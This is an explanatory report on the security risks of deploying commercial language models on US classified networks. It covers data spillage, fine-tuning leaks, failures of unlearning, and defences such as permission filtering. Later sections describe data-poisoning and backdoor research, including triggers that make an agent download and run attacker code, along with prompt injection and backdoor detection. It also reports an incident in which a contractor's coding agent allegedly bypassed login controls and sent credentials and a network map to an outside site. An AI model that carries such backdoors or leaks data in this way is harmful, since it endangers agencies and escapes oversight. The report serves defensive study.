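# Security risks of running large language models on classified intelligence networks

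## Classified networks, commercial models and the 2024 guidance

Large language models, such as the commercial products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, learn patterns from very large collections of text and then write answers, summaries and computer code on request. Since 2024, US intelligence and defence agencies have run such models on classified networks, which are separated from the public internet and approved to hold information up to a stated level, such as Secret or Top Secret. Officials want the models to help read the classified material, which grows every day. This use creates four security risks: secrets can cross classification levels through a model, an adversary can poison the training data, text from open sources such as news sites can carry hidden instructions, and the agencies come to depend on the companies that make the models.

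### Levels, compartments and air gaps

The US government has three main levels of classification, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. A clearance sets the highest level a person may see, but under the need-to-know rule, cleared staff see only what their work requires. Some material is also held in compartments, which are open only to people approved for them, whatever their clearance. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, German (2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, who explains that an analyst covering Iraq should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If such a report appeared on that analyst's screen, it would count as data spillage, which means information reaching a system or person not approved for it, whether or not a foreign spy is involved.

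Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is sensitive but not classified. The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an "Impact Level" based on the data it may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information and CUI, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

An air gap is the absence of any ordinary connection between a network and the internet. Data still enters and leaves by cross-domain transfer, a controlled movement between networks of different classification. Analysts receive news reports and social media posts this way, and a report with its secrets removed may be sent to a less classified network. A lot of outside content therefore enters air-gapped networks legitimately.

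### What a model holds and what it looks up

A model is, for practical purposes, its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the maker's help. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a program searches a store of documents for the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the model's input beside the question. The model then answers using both. In a 2024 report on the Pentagon's plans, Breaking Defense borrowed a comparison from IBM in which a model on its own is like a student taking an exam from memory, and retrieval lets the student consult the textbook.

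Fine-tuning a model on classified reports puts some of their content into weights that every user of the model shares. With retrieval, the reports stay in a library, and an administrator can decide who may search it. In the systems German describes, an Iraq analyst queries only an Iraq library, and the software often deletes questions and answers when the session ends.

### How a commercial model reaches an analyst

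The vendor first trains the model on its own machines, largely on text from the internet. Agencies have considered training their own models, but in 2024 they saw little reason to. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's study group on generative AI, told an audience that such models were "fricking expensive to build" and that he could not justify the money for something the department might not need, though he said that could change. Breaking Defense reported a similar view from John Beieler of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who favored using general models and fine-tuning them where the agencies have data that nobody else has.

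A copy of the weights then goes to a cloud service cleared for classified work. The firm that makes the model often doesn't host it. Anthropic makes Claude, for instance, while Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the software platform and the servers that brought it onto classified networks. Security depends on moving the whole model. Stephen Wallace, chief technology officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, said his staff had many times found products whose front end ran in a government cloud while the model ran in commercial space, so users' queries flowed out to it. The agency does not allow this.

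The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the testing of each new Claude model due for deployment. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before they approve the model for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. This account rests on Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not dispute.

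Analysts start asking questions only after the model has been tested, with retrieved documents in the input. Processing a file does not change the model's weights, so the next user gets the same model. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, explained the purpose in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024): "You don't want it to learn on the questions that you're asking" and then reveal them. In Claude's case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that the vendor cannot see the prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. An improved version is a completely new model and has to be tested again.

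According to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), agencies that use the company's Top Secret cloud may choose to fine-tune its OpenAI models on their own data. The models are therefore static only by default.

### Deployments since 2024

The CIA had a chatbot for unclassified work in 2023. On 2 May 2024, Microsoft switched on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in an air-gapped cloud. The project had taken 18 months and included the overhaul of a supercomputer in Iowa. Manson reported that about 10,000 people could in theory use the model, and a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it after it went live. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft announced that its OpenAI service, which by then offered the newer GPT-4o, was authorised for Top Secret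 work under the intelligence community's directive.

Open Magazine's *The Claude War* dates Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon to November 2024, and according to the court's order, intelligence and defence agencies used Claude from that year. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic first announced the models publicly that June, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. Access was limited to people working in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that a person familiar with the product confirmed it could run at top secret level.

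For a while Claude was nearly the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has since said that the department was "solely reliant on one model". German more cautiously describes Claude as "among the only" models approved there, which is probably more accurate given Microsoft's authorisation of January 2025.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcements gave no availability dates for the models. Some of the companies were still settling contract details.

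The best public indication of what now runs at classified level comes from Michael. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported his estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Claude, with the rest due to follow by the end of that month. Military users of Maven, a Palantir system on which Claude used to run, now have newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The work is moving because the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and a federal appeals court has upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The NSA may be an exception. Breaking Defense mentioned reports in May that it was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban, though that use may not have been on a classified network.

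GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, handles only unclassified information and CUI, so it does not belong in this list, although the same companies supply it and press reports often mention the two together. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million users in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August, cleared to Impact Level 5, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The "military ChatGPT" of that week's headlines is a tool for planning papers, logistics and administration. It has no access to databases of top secret files, and evidence about its performance is of little use for judging the networks that hold them.

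### The guidance of April 2024

On 15 April 2024, about two weeks before Microsoft's air-gapped model went live, the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (hereafter the 2024 guidance), an eleven-page document on running AI that somebody else has built. The agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It was the first guidance the Center had led.

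The 2024 guidance builds on two earlier documents, which CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* also recommends. "Guidelines for secure AI system development" (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partners, covers design, development and use. The 2024 guidance expands that document's sections on deployment, operation and maintenance, and refers readers to the original for the rest. "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" (January 2024), from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners, is the source of some of the protective measures.

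NSA (2024) announced the document as support for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run externally built AI, which is a fair description of the people who put Claude or GPT-4 on a classified network. However, the document excludes organisations that merely use AI deployed by others. Read literally, this would leave out an agency whose analysts query a model that Microsoft or Palantir operates for them, and the advice would then apply to the contractor.

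The first of its three parts covers the environment where the model will run. The agencies tell deployers to obtain a threat model from the developer (an account of who might attack the system and how), mark the boundary between the AI and other systems, encrypt sensitive data, and assume that an intruder is already inside. The second part covers the AI system. Deployers should check each file's origin and integrity with digital signatures, inspect imported models in a separate zone before use, log inputs and outputs, and keep an earlier version ready in case a new one causes problems. The third part covers operation and maintenance, with advice on access controls, staff training, outside penetration tests, and a full evaluation before any new version goes into service.

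The agencies put the most emphasis on protecting the model's weights, which they call "the essence of the AI system". They want any access to the weights to require two people acting together, and they want the weights stored in an isolated vault or enclave. They also want hardware shielded against emanations, the stray signals from which an eavesdropper can reconstruct data. They reason that weights embody the computing power, data and technical refinements that went into training, so a thief who copies them gets all of it. This reasoning is sound, but it mostly concerns intruders and thieves, and several problems peculiar to classified networks can arise without either.

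Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the user did not write it as one.

| Risk | What the agencies advise | What they leave out |
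|---|---|---|
| Secrets crossing levels or compartments | Access controls by role or, preferably, by personal attributes; monitoring for attempts to elicit data from the model | Classification levels, compartments and spillage |
| Poisoned training data | A catalogue of trusted data sources, as help against poisoning and backdoors; a look at the developer's list of sources "when available" | What to do when the developer supplies no list |
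| Prompt injection | Validation and sanitisation of all input, with prompt injection as the example | How to tell an instruction from ordinary text in a document |
| Dependence on vendors | A review of the supply chain for outside models and data; security requirements in contracts | The loss of a vendor, or a dispute with one |

The guidance mentions poisoning and prompt injection by name only once each. The gap in the first row is larger than it looks, because the access controls there govern who may use the model but not which documents may inform a given user's answer. Controlling the documents is the harder problem on a network with many compartments. The agencies endorse "least privilege", the principle that users should have no more access than they need, which is related to need-to-know. However, they do not explain what it would require of a model that draws on a shared library.

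The 2024 guidance is general advice, and its omissions are defensible. The document is public and written for anyone who brings AI into a "high-threat, high-value" setting. Classified systems also have their own approval rules, such as the directive under which Microsoft obtained its authorisation, and NSA promised further guidance on data security, model testing and other subjects. An account of the debate about classified networks therefore has to draw on court records, officials' remarks, vendors' announcements and researchers' experiments on unclassified models.

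## How classified information can cross levels through a model

Data spillage occurs whenever information reaches a system or person not approved for its classification and compartment. If an analyst with a Top Secret clearance reads a report from a compartment she has not joined, that is a spill, even if she is loyal, tells her security officer at once and does no harm with it. Theft occurs when an outsider breaks in, or recruits an insider, and takes the data. The vaults and encryption in the 2024 guidance protect against theft but do little about spillage, which can occur when the software is working as designed and the reader is authorised to use the system.

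Language models can cause spillage in four ways. A user, or an agent (a model that uses tools and takes several steps on a user's behalf), can put protected data into a system not approved for it. Retrieval can show readers documents outside their compartments. A model fine-tuned on classified data can repeat it. A model can also combine unclassified items into a conclusion that should be classified.

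### Protected data in unapproved systems

The simplest spills can happen without any fault in the model. ClearanceJobs, citing Politico, describes a senior CISA official who asked to experiment with a public AI platform. Sensitive but unclassified contracting information was entered into it, and the agency's security controls flagged the material. Staff at the parent department already had an approved chatbot. Ensar Seker, security chief at the threat intelligence firm SOCRadar, said the agency had both the tools and the awareness, and that the problem came from an exception someone had granted.

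For another user to see information placed in a commercial model, the provider would normally have to train a later model on the conversation, and that model would then have to reproduce it. Ross Coffman, a retired general who now runs the company Forward Edge-AI, overstates the risk when he tells the same outlet that such information "becomes accessible to all". Seker more carefully says that the agency can no longer verify who keeps the data or what they do with it. On either account, the spill happens at upload under the definition above.

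An agent can make the same mistake faster and with more access. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED report of 29 October by Vittoria Elliott. According to WIRED's sources, an Accenture contractor connected a Pentagon system to a personal account on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then ran on the network for two months. The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. This gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent also needed internet access for its tasks and appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has flagged as high risk.

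The network was unclassified. Several intelligence agencies use the system, but it holds CUI and runs on NIPRNet, a heavily secured Pentagon network that connects to the internet. The allegations rest on WIRED's anonymous sources, who also say that Accenture did not at first report the incident to the government, although contractors have 72 hours to do so. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, but it did not say who carried out the investigation. The Defense Department does not comment on the status of its networks.

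An air gap would have stopped this leak, since the agent could have reached neither Anthropic's servers nor the website, but it would not stop an agent with an administrator's login from copying files between two systems on the same classified network, which is enough to cause a spill. Users' habits with chatbots may add to the problem. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, cites research in which people often disclosed more to chatbots than to other people or to questionnaires. Those studies were about personal disclosure, so they are only suggestive evidence of how cleared staff treat official secrets.

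### Retrieval across compartments

Retrieval selects passages by similarity in meaning, regardless of compartment. Suppose an agency loads all its reports into one library, and the search program runs under an account that can read everything. An analyst who covers Iraq asks about missile deliveries. The closest passage comes from a covert source in China, so the program places it in the model's input, and the model uses it in the answer. The analyst did nothing wrong and may not realise where the information came from.

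Classification labels are easy to lose because these programs usually cut documents into small pieces. *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024) reports the best results with pieces of 300 to 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Each piece must carry its document's label so that the program can check it against the reader's permissions.

A passage that the reader is not allowed to see should never reach the model's input. Telling the model not to reveal the passage is not enough. Ahmadi and colleagues, who work for a defence contractor in Alabama, tested more than 100 models and found that all of them sometimes fail to follow instructions. Instructions that an adversary has hidden in a document can also cause leaks.

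### Working out the label of an answer

The standard rule for keeping levels apart dates from the 1970s, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised it at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. It has two parts:

- **No reading up.** A person or program may read only information that its own label covers. The level must be high enough, and the label must include every compartment the information belongs to.
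- **No writing down.** A program working at one label may not write to a place with a lower one. Otherwise it could read a Top Secret file and copy the contents into a Secret one.

Applied to a model, the rule yields a label for each answer. The model may have used anything in its input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts, so the label has to protect all of it. If source *i* has level *Lᵢ*, compartments *Cᵢ* and a list *Rᵢ* of countries allowed to see it, then the answer has:

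- level = max(*L₁*, …, *Lₙ*), the highest level of any source
- compartments = *C₁* ∪ … ∪ *Cₙ*, every compartment that appears in any source
- countries = *R₁* ∩ … ∩ *Rₙ*, only the countries that appear on every list

Bell and LaPadula dealt with levels and compartments. The line about countries extends the same reasoning to the release markings that the US puts on documents it shares with allies. Take a Secret report releasable to the Five Eyes and a Top Secret, US-only report from a compartment called X:

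| | Level | Compartments | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | Secret | None | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand |
| Report B | Top Secret | X | US |
| Answer drawing on both | Top Secret | X | US |

A British officer with permission to read all of Report A is not allowed to read the model's answer, and nor is an American who has a Top Secret clearance but no access to compartment X. This applies even if the answer only restates a sentence from Report A, because the input also included Report B.

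An answer's classification label can rise during a conversation but never fall, because earlier questions and answers normally stay in the model's input. Deleting the session, as the systems that German describes often do, resets the label. But if an analyst saves the answer and the agency adds it to the library, it keeps its high label, which spreads to whatever draws on it next. Answers drift towards the highest label in the collection, and fewer people can read them, unless someone with the authority to downgrade an answer checks it and does so. These checks are slow and use up some of the time that the model was supposed to save.

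### Secrets in the weights

The same rule restricts fine-tuned models much more. Any training document may leave traces in the weights, so the model takes the combined label of its entire training set, and every answer carries that label whatever the question. A model fine-tuned on reports from fifty compartments would be open only to someone approved for all fifty, and there may be no such person. Copying its weights to a lower network would count as writing down. A commercial model trained on public text doesn't have this problem because it starts out unclassified, and an agency can copy it to a higher network.

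Models can repeat their training data. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which researchers asked a model to keep repeating the word "poem", and it eventually produced real names and email addresses from its training set. They also ran their own experiment on fifteen unpublished design documents for one of their company's products. Nine of the documents mentioned Unreal Engine, the software used to build the product, and the team treated this as the secret. They removed every mention of it from four of the nine, which eliminated about 70% of all mentions. They then used a larger model to turn the documents into 1,568 questions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on these. When asked what software the developers had used, the fine-tuned model answered correctly.

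The experiment falls short of demonstrating that a model can defeat deliberate obfuscation, although the team presents it that way. Five documents still named Unreal Engine openly, so the model could have repeated what it had read there, and the team asked it only one question. The experiment does illustrate a practical danger, which is that redacting most mentions of a secret before fine-tuning does not remove the secret.

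Information is hard to remove from a model after training. An administrator can delete a file from a library so that later searches no longer find it, but training on a document makes small changes to a very large number of weights, and other documents change the same weights. Ahmadi and colleagues put the number at millions or even billions and judged the changes "incredibly difficult or impossible to track and undo".

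Researchers have tried to get around this with machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it stops producing chosen material. Experiments from 2024 suggest that these methods often hide information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several methods, then retrained the models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and tested them on others. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its original level. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that compressing an unlearned model, by storing its weights with less precision, could restore much of the lost knowledge. The share the model retained rose from 21% to 83% on average. Deeb and Roger also found that facts added by fine-tuning seemed harder to recover than facts from the original training. That is more encouraging for agencies,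 but it falls far short of the assurance a security officer would want after a spill.

The reliable fix is to discard the fine-tuned weights, return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the document. This is manageable for a small model. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that training the latest version of TRACLM, a US Army model, took 26 hours on a workstation with four graphics processors. A frontier model would take far more computing. In either case, the agency would have to find every copy of the old weights and test the new version before using it.

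### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, staff would combine a copy of the model with the data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

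The Decoder describes the plan as a break with existing practice, in which models could read classified data but not learn from it. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement in January 2025 that agencies could fine-tune models on their own data in its Top Secret cloud. Perhaps no agency had done so, or perhaps the official meant only training by the companies that make the models.

The report drew immediate criticism, and German suggests that compartments were among the reasons. Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, told him that if every analyst's assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the choice a Catch-22 because a model given enough data to do its job would hold too much information. Raymond has a commercial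 interest, since his company prepares documents for the retrieval systems that agencies would use instead, but his objection still follows from the label rule. Accredited buildings and cleared engineers protect the data during training, but the problem with compartments begins when people start asking the model questions.

Harding's concern about usefulness is also valid, but agencies may not need to train on secrets to get a more useful model. Ruiz and Sell used no classified text for TRACLM. They collected more than 4,300 public Army publications, and for the latest version they combined about 500,000 questions and answers made from these with about 300,000 from an open-source dataset. That version beat a model with eight times as many parameters on three of five Army tests. It learned the Army's vocabulary and doctrine, which is much of what an off-the-shelf model lacks, and retrieval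 could supply classified facts when a question requires them. This approach would miss skills that can be learned only from classified material, such as reading a type of sensor image that has no public equivalent, and the case for the Pentagon's plan is strongest for those skills.

### Aggregation

Labeling an answer with the highest classification among its sources fails when the sources are more sensitive together than separately. An answer based on a hundred unclassified items is labeled unclassified, even though the items together may reveal a secret. This problem, called aggregation or classification by compilation, concerned security officers long before language models existed.

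*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 survey, raised the possibility that future models would piece together a military strategy from scattered data, but said the likelihood needed further study. When an audience member asked about this in 2024, Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's generative AI task force, Task Force Lima, had already answered the question about five times that day. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, he replied, "I can't officially say if it's a problem yet", but said he could "theorize pretty confidently" that it was, since people already aggregate data without AI, and models do it faster and with far more material. He gave the example of a few minor details about a unit's activities that together show where the unit will be and when. Combining maintenance manuals can be revealing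 in the same way.

Lugo also raised a less discussed problem, that a model may produce a conclusion that looks classified but is false. Checking the conclusion requires comparing it with the real secret, which nobody can properly do on the unclassified network where the answer appeared. His task force was writing a classification guide for language models and supporting an interagency team doing the same for the rest of the government.

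CUI is the information most likely to become classified when a model combines it. Coffman says that combining several sources of CUI can raise the result to Secret or higher. Ahmadi and colleagues expect a model's proper classification to rise as it takes in more data, until its intended users are no longer cleared to use it. The risk remains largely unmeasured. Ruiz and Sell thought TRACLM was very unlikely to produce classified content, but they named compilation as a risk for all language models and invited other researchers to supply "concrete findings". The risk has probably grown since Lugo and the Army team discussed it in 2024, because models have become much better at long research tasks.

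### Remedies

A system can close the retrieval route by filtering documents by the reader's permissions before it searches them. Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, attach a clearance level and a list of permitted roles to every document, and the program searches only the documents that the user's role and clearance both allow. Ahmadi and colleagues go further and separate the libraries altogether. In their example, five operators each have approval to see data on one type of helicopter. Each operator gets a separate index and running copy of the model, which the system destroys when the session ends.

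Özgür and Uygun offer a design without experiments, and it has no field for the countries allowed to see a document, which an alliance would need. Filtering also depends on correct labels and up-to-date permissions. Even so, filtering is the best of the available measures because it relies on ordinary access control rather than on the model behaving as intended. An agency would have to add it to the access controls that the 2024 guidance recommends.

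Separate models for each level prevent fine-tuning from leaking information between levels, provided that each model learns only from documents its users may see. Özgür and Uygun propose a set of "experts", one for each combination of role and level. Four roles and five levels make twenty experts, and a routing program ignores those that the user has no right to consult. The routing program and any parts that the experts share must also not have been trained on restricted documents, or they could leak secrets. Separate models are practical for a few levels, but not for a large intelligence agency's compartments. A model that reasons across several compartments needs its own version for each combination of approvals, and ten compartments have 1,024 combinations.

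Another approach keeps classified text away from any model the agency doesn't trust. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model running the agent may be hostile. The agent never receives the documents. It writes a short program to process them, for example to compare two contracts and summarise the changes. The documents arrive in a software wrapper, and the program may apply to them only functions that cannot write a file, send a message or affect anything else outside. A compiler checks this before the program runs and rejects any code that could let the contents out. A trusted local model writes the summary, which stays in the wrapper until someone with permission opens it. In the team's experiments, agents wrote code under these restrictions with no significant loss of performance, and the checks reliably stopped leaks.

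This design stops agents from sending data to unapproved systems, but only if they run inside the harness. A contractor who gives a login to a personal agent bypasses it. When people send the data themselves, the remedies are blocking uploads to outside services, monitoring, and an approved tool good enough that staff don't want another. The agency also still has to rely on the local model. If someone has fine-tuned that model on secrets from other compartments, its summaries can repeat them.

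None of these measures prevents disclosure through aggregation, since the reader may be entitled to every item that goes into the answer. Smaller libraries give a model less to combine, but they also keep it from finding connections that analysts want. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest identifying aggregation limits and training operators to respect them, which assumes that somebody can tell in advance which combinations are dangerous.

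The Pentagon is trying to automate classification labeling. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials have made. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately say which AI models it would use. An Air Force notice in August described the problems that make automation attractive, including high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

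ACME does not close any of the four routes by itself. It could make filtering more reliable by correcting bad labels, and faster downgrading would ease the upward drift of answers. Testing it will be difficult because past human decisions are an imperfect standard. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), a study of US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, found that some of the software's apparent mistakes were mistakes by the officials who had classified the cables. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but might also spread errors faster. He also warned about aggregation, because quicker declassification makes more pieces of information public and an adversary can combine them.

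## Poisoned training data and prompt injection from open sources

An adversary who can't steal an agency's secrets may still be able to influence the answers analysts get from its models. Before a model is delivered, the attacker can poison its training data by planting documents where the vendor will collect text. The effect stays in the weights of every copy of the model. Prompt injection happens after deployment, when the model reads a document containing an instruction planted by the attacker while answering a question. The effect usually ends with that answer because the weights don't change.

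An air gap does not stop data poisoning or prompt injection, because the agencies themselves bring the affected models and documents across it. The vendor trains the model on public web pages, which an attacker can poison, and the agency then installs the weights on its classified network. The agency also uses cross-domain transfer to import news reports and social media posts, which can contain an attacker's instructions to the model.

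### Confidentiality and integrity

The Bell–LaPadula rule allows both of these movements, since it only stops information from flowing down. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, wrote a matching rule for integrity in the 1970s. It labels data by how trustworthy it is and forbids a process from relying on data less trustworthy than itself. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies both rules to agents. Bell–LaPadula lets a web page flow up to a Top Secret network, but Biba's rule stops the page from influencing any action that requires trusted input.

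An answer takes the highest classification level and the lowest integrity level among its sources.

An answer based on a Top Secret report and an anonymous blog post is classified Top Secret, but it is no more trustworthy than the blog post. Analysts know how to discount a weak source, but they can do so only if they can see that the model used it.

### How many documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training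 text. Each document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it encountered the trigger and then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined success when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If an agency fine-tunes a model on its own reports, an adversary who feeds the agency false reports would therefore not need to supply a large share of the collection.

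Gibberish is easy to notice, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

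In a follow-up that filled part of this gap, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. In the more effective version, the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally on the target's machine. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest agent issued the command at least once on 93% of prompts, the middle one on 52% and the smallest on 13%.

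When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to get the agent to read, the largest agent's rate fell to about 10%. The rate was 1.4% in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents.

The naturally occurring trigger matters most for classified networks because the attacker needs no access to the network after delivery. The command that Hu and colleagues tested would fail there because the agent could not reach the attacker's server, so an attacker would have to choose a behaviour that works offline, such as deleting files or giving a false answer about a particular country. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command and leave open whether more adaptable behaviour would survive later training as well.

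### Propaganda written for models

Planted text has to get into the training set before it can do anything. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments that automated accounts post under web articles. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)
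= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Automated posting makes that feasible. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the documents that Souly and colleagues used were about thirty times longer, so 250 comments may not be enough. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting on stored copies of pages and used one public filtering system. A vendor's own filters may remove more or less.

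Text meant to trap crawlers has reached a training set outside the laboratory at least once. Some website owners run Nepenthes, a tool that leads AI companies' crawlers through a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that a large web archive had captured 53 of these pages and that one had reached FineWeb, a public training set. Filters are weaker against text that looks competent. A standard filter passed 93.6% of the code that another tool, Poison Fountain, served to crawlers, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of its samples.

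Researchers disagree about how much planted text changes a finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest raw model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the gap shrank from 19 points to under 3. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

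One possible explanation is that the experiments planted different things. Ordinary later training may dilute a general preference, but it includes nothing to correct a rule about a trigger that never appears in the training data. If so, broad propaganda should fade and narrow backdoors should last. This is only a guess, because nobody has yet tested both on the same models.

Tests of public chatbots have also produced conflicting results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a large network of pro-Kremlin sites, in about a third of its tests. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put the figure at 5% in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and attributed most of the problem to gaps in reliable coverage. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so both results may reflect what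 the chatbots looked up more than how they were trained. The equivalent risk on a classified network is that the only article on an obscure subject in its library of open-source material comes from a propagandist.

### Whether testing finds backdoors

Ordinary tests often miss backdoors because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built scored within one point of clean models on general benchmarks. The Pentagon's tests of new Claude versions would probably miss a backdoor too, unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

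IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research agency, started its TrojAI program in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, since a buyer often can't inspect the training data. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It did better on larger models but took much more computing power.

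In one round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors perfectly separated poisoned language models from clean ones. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. An unreliable trigger can still serve an attacker whose target uses the model every day. The program did not cover models larger than about seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues concluded that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is completely removed.

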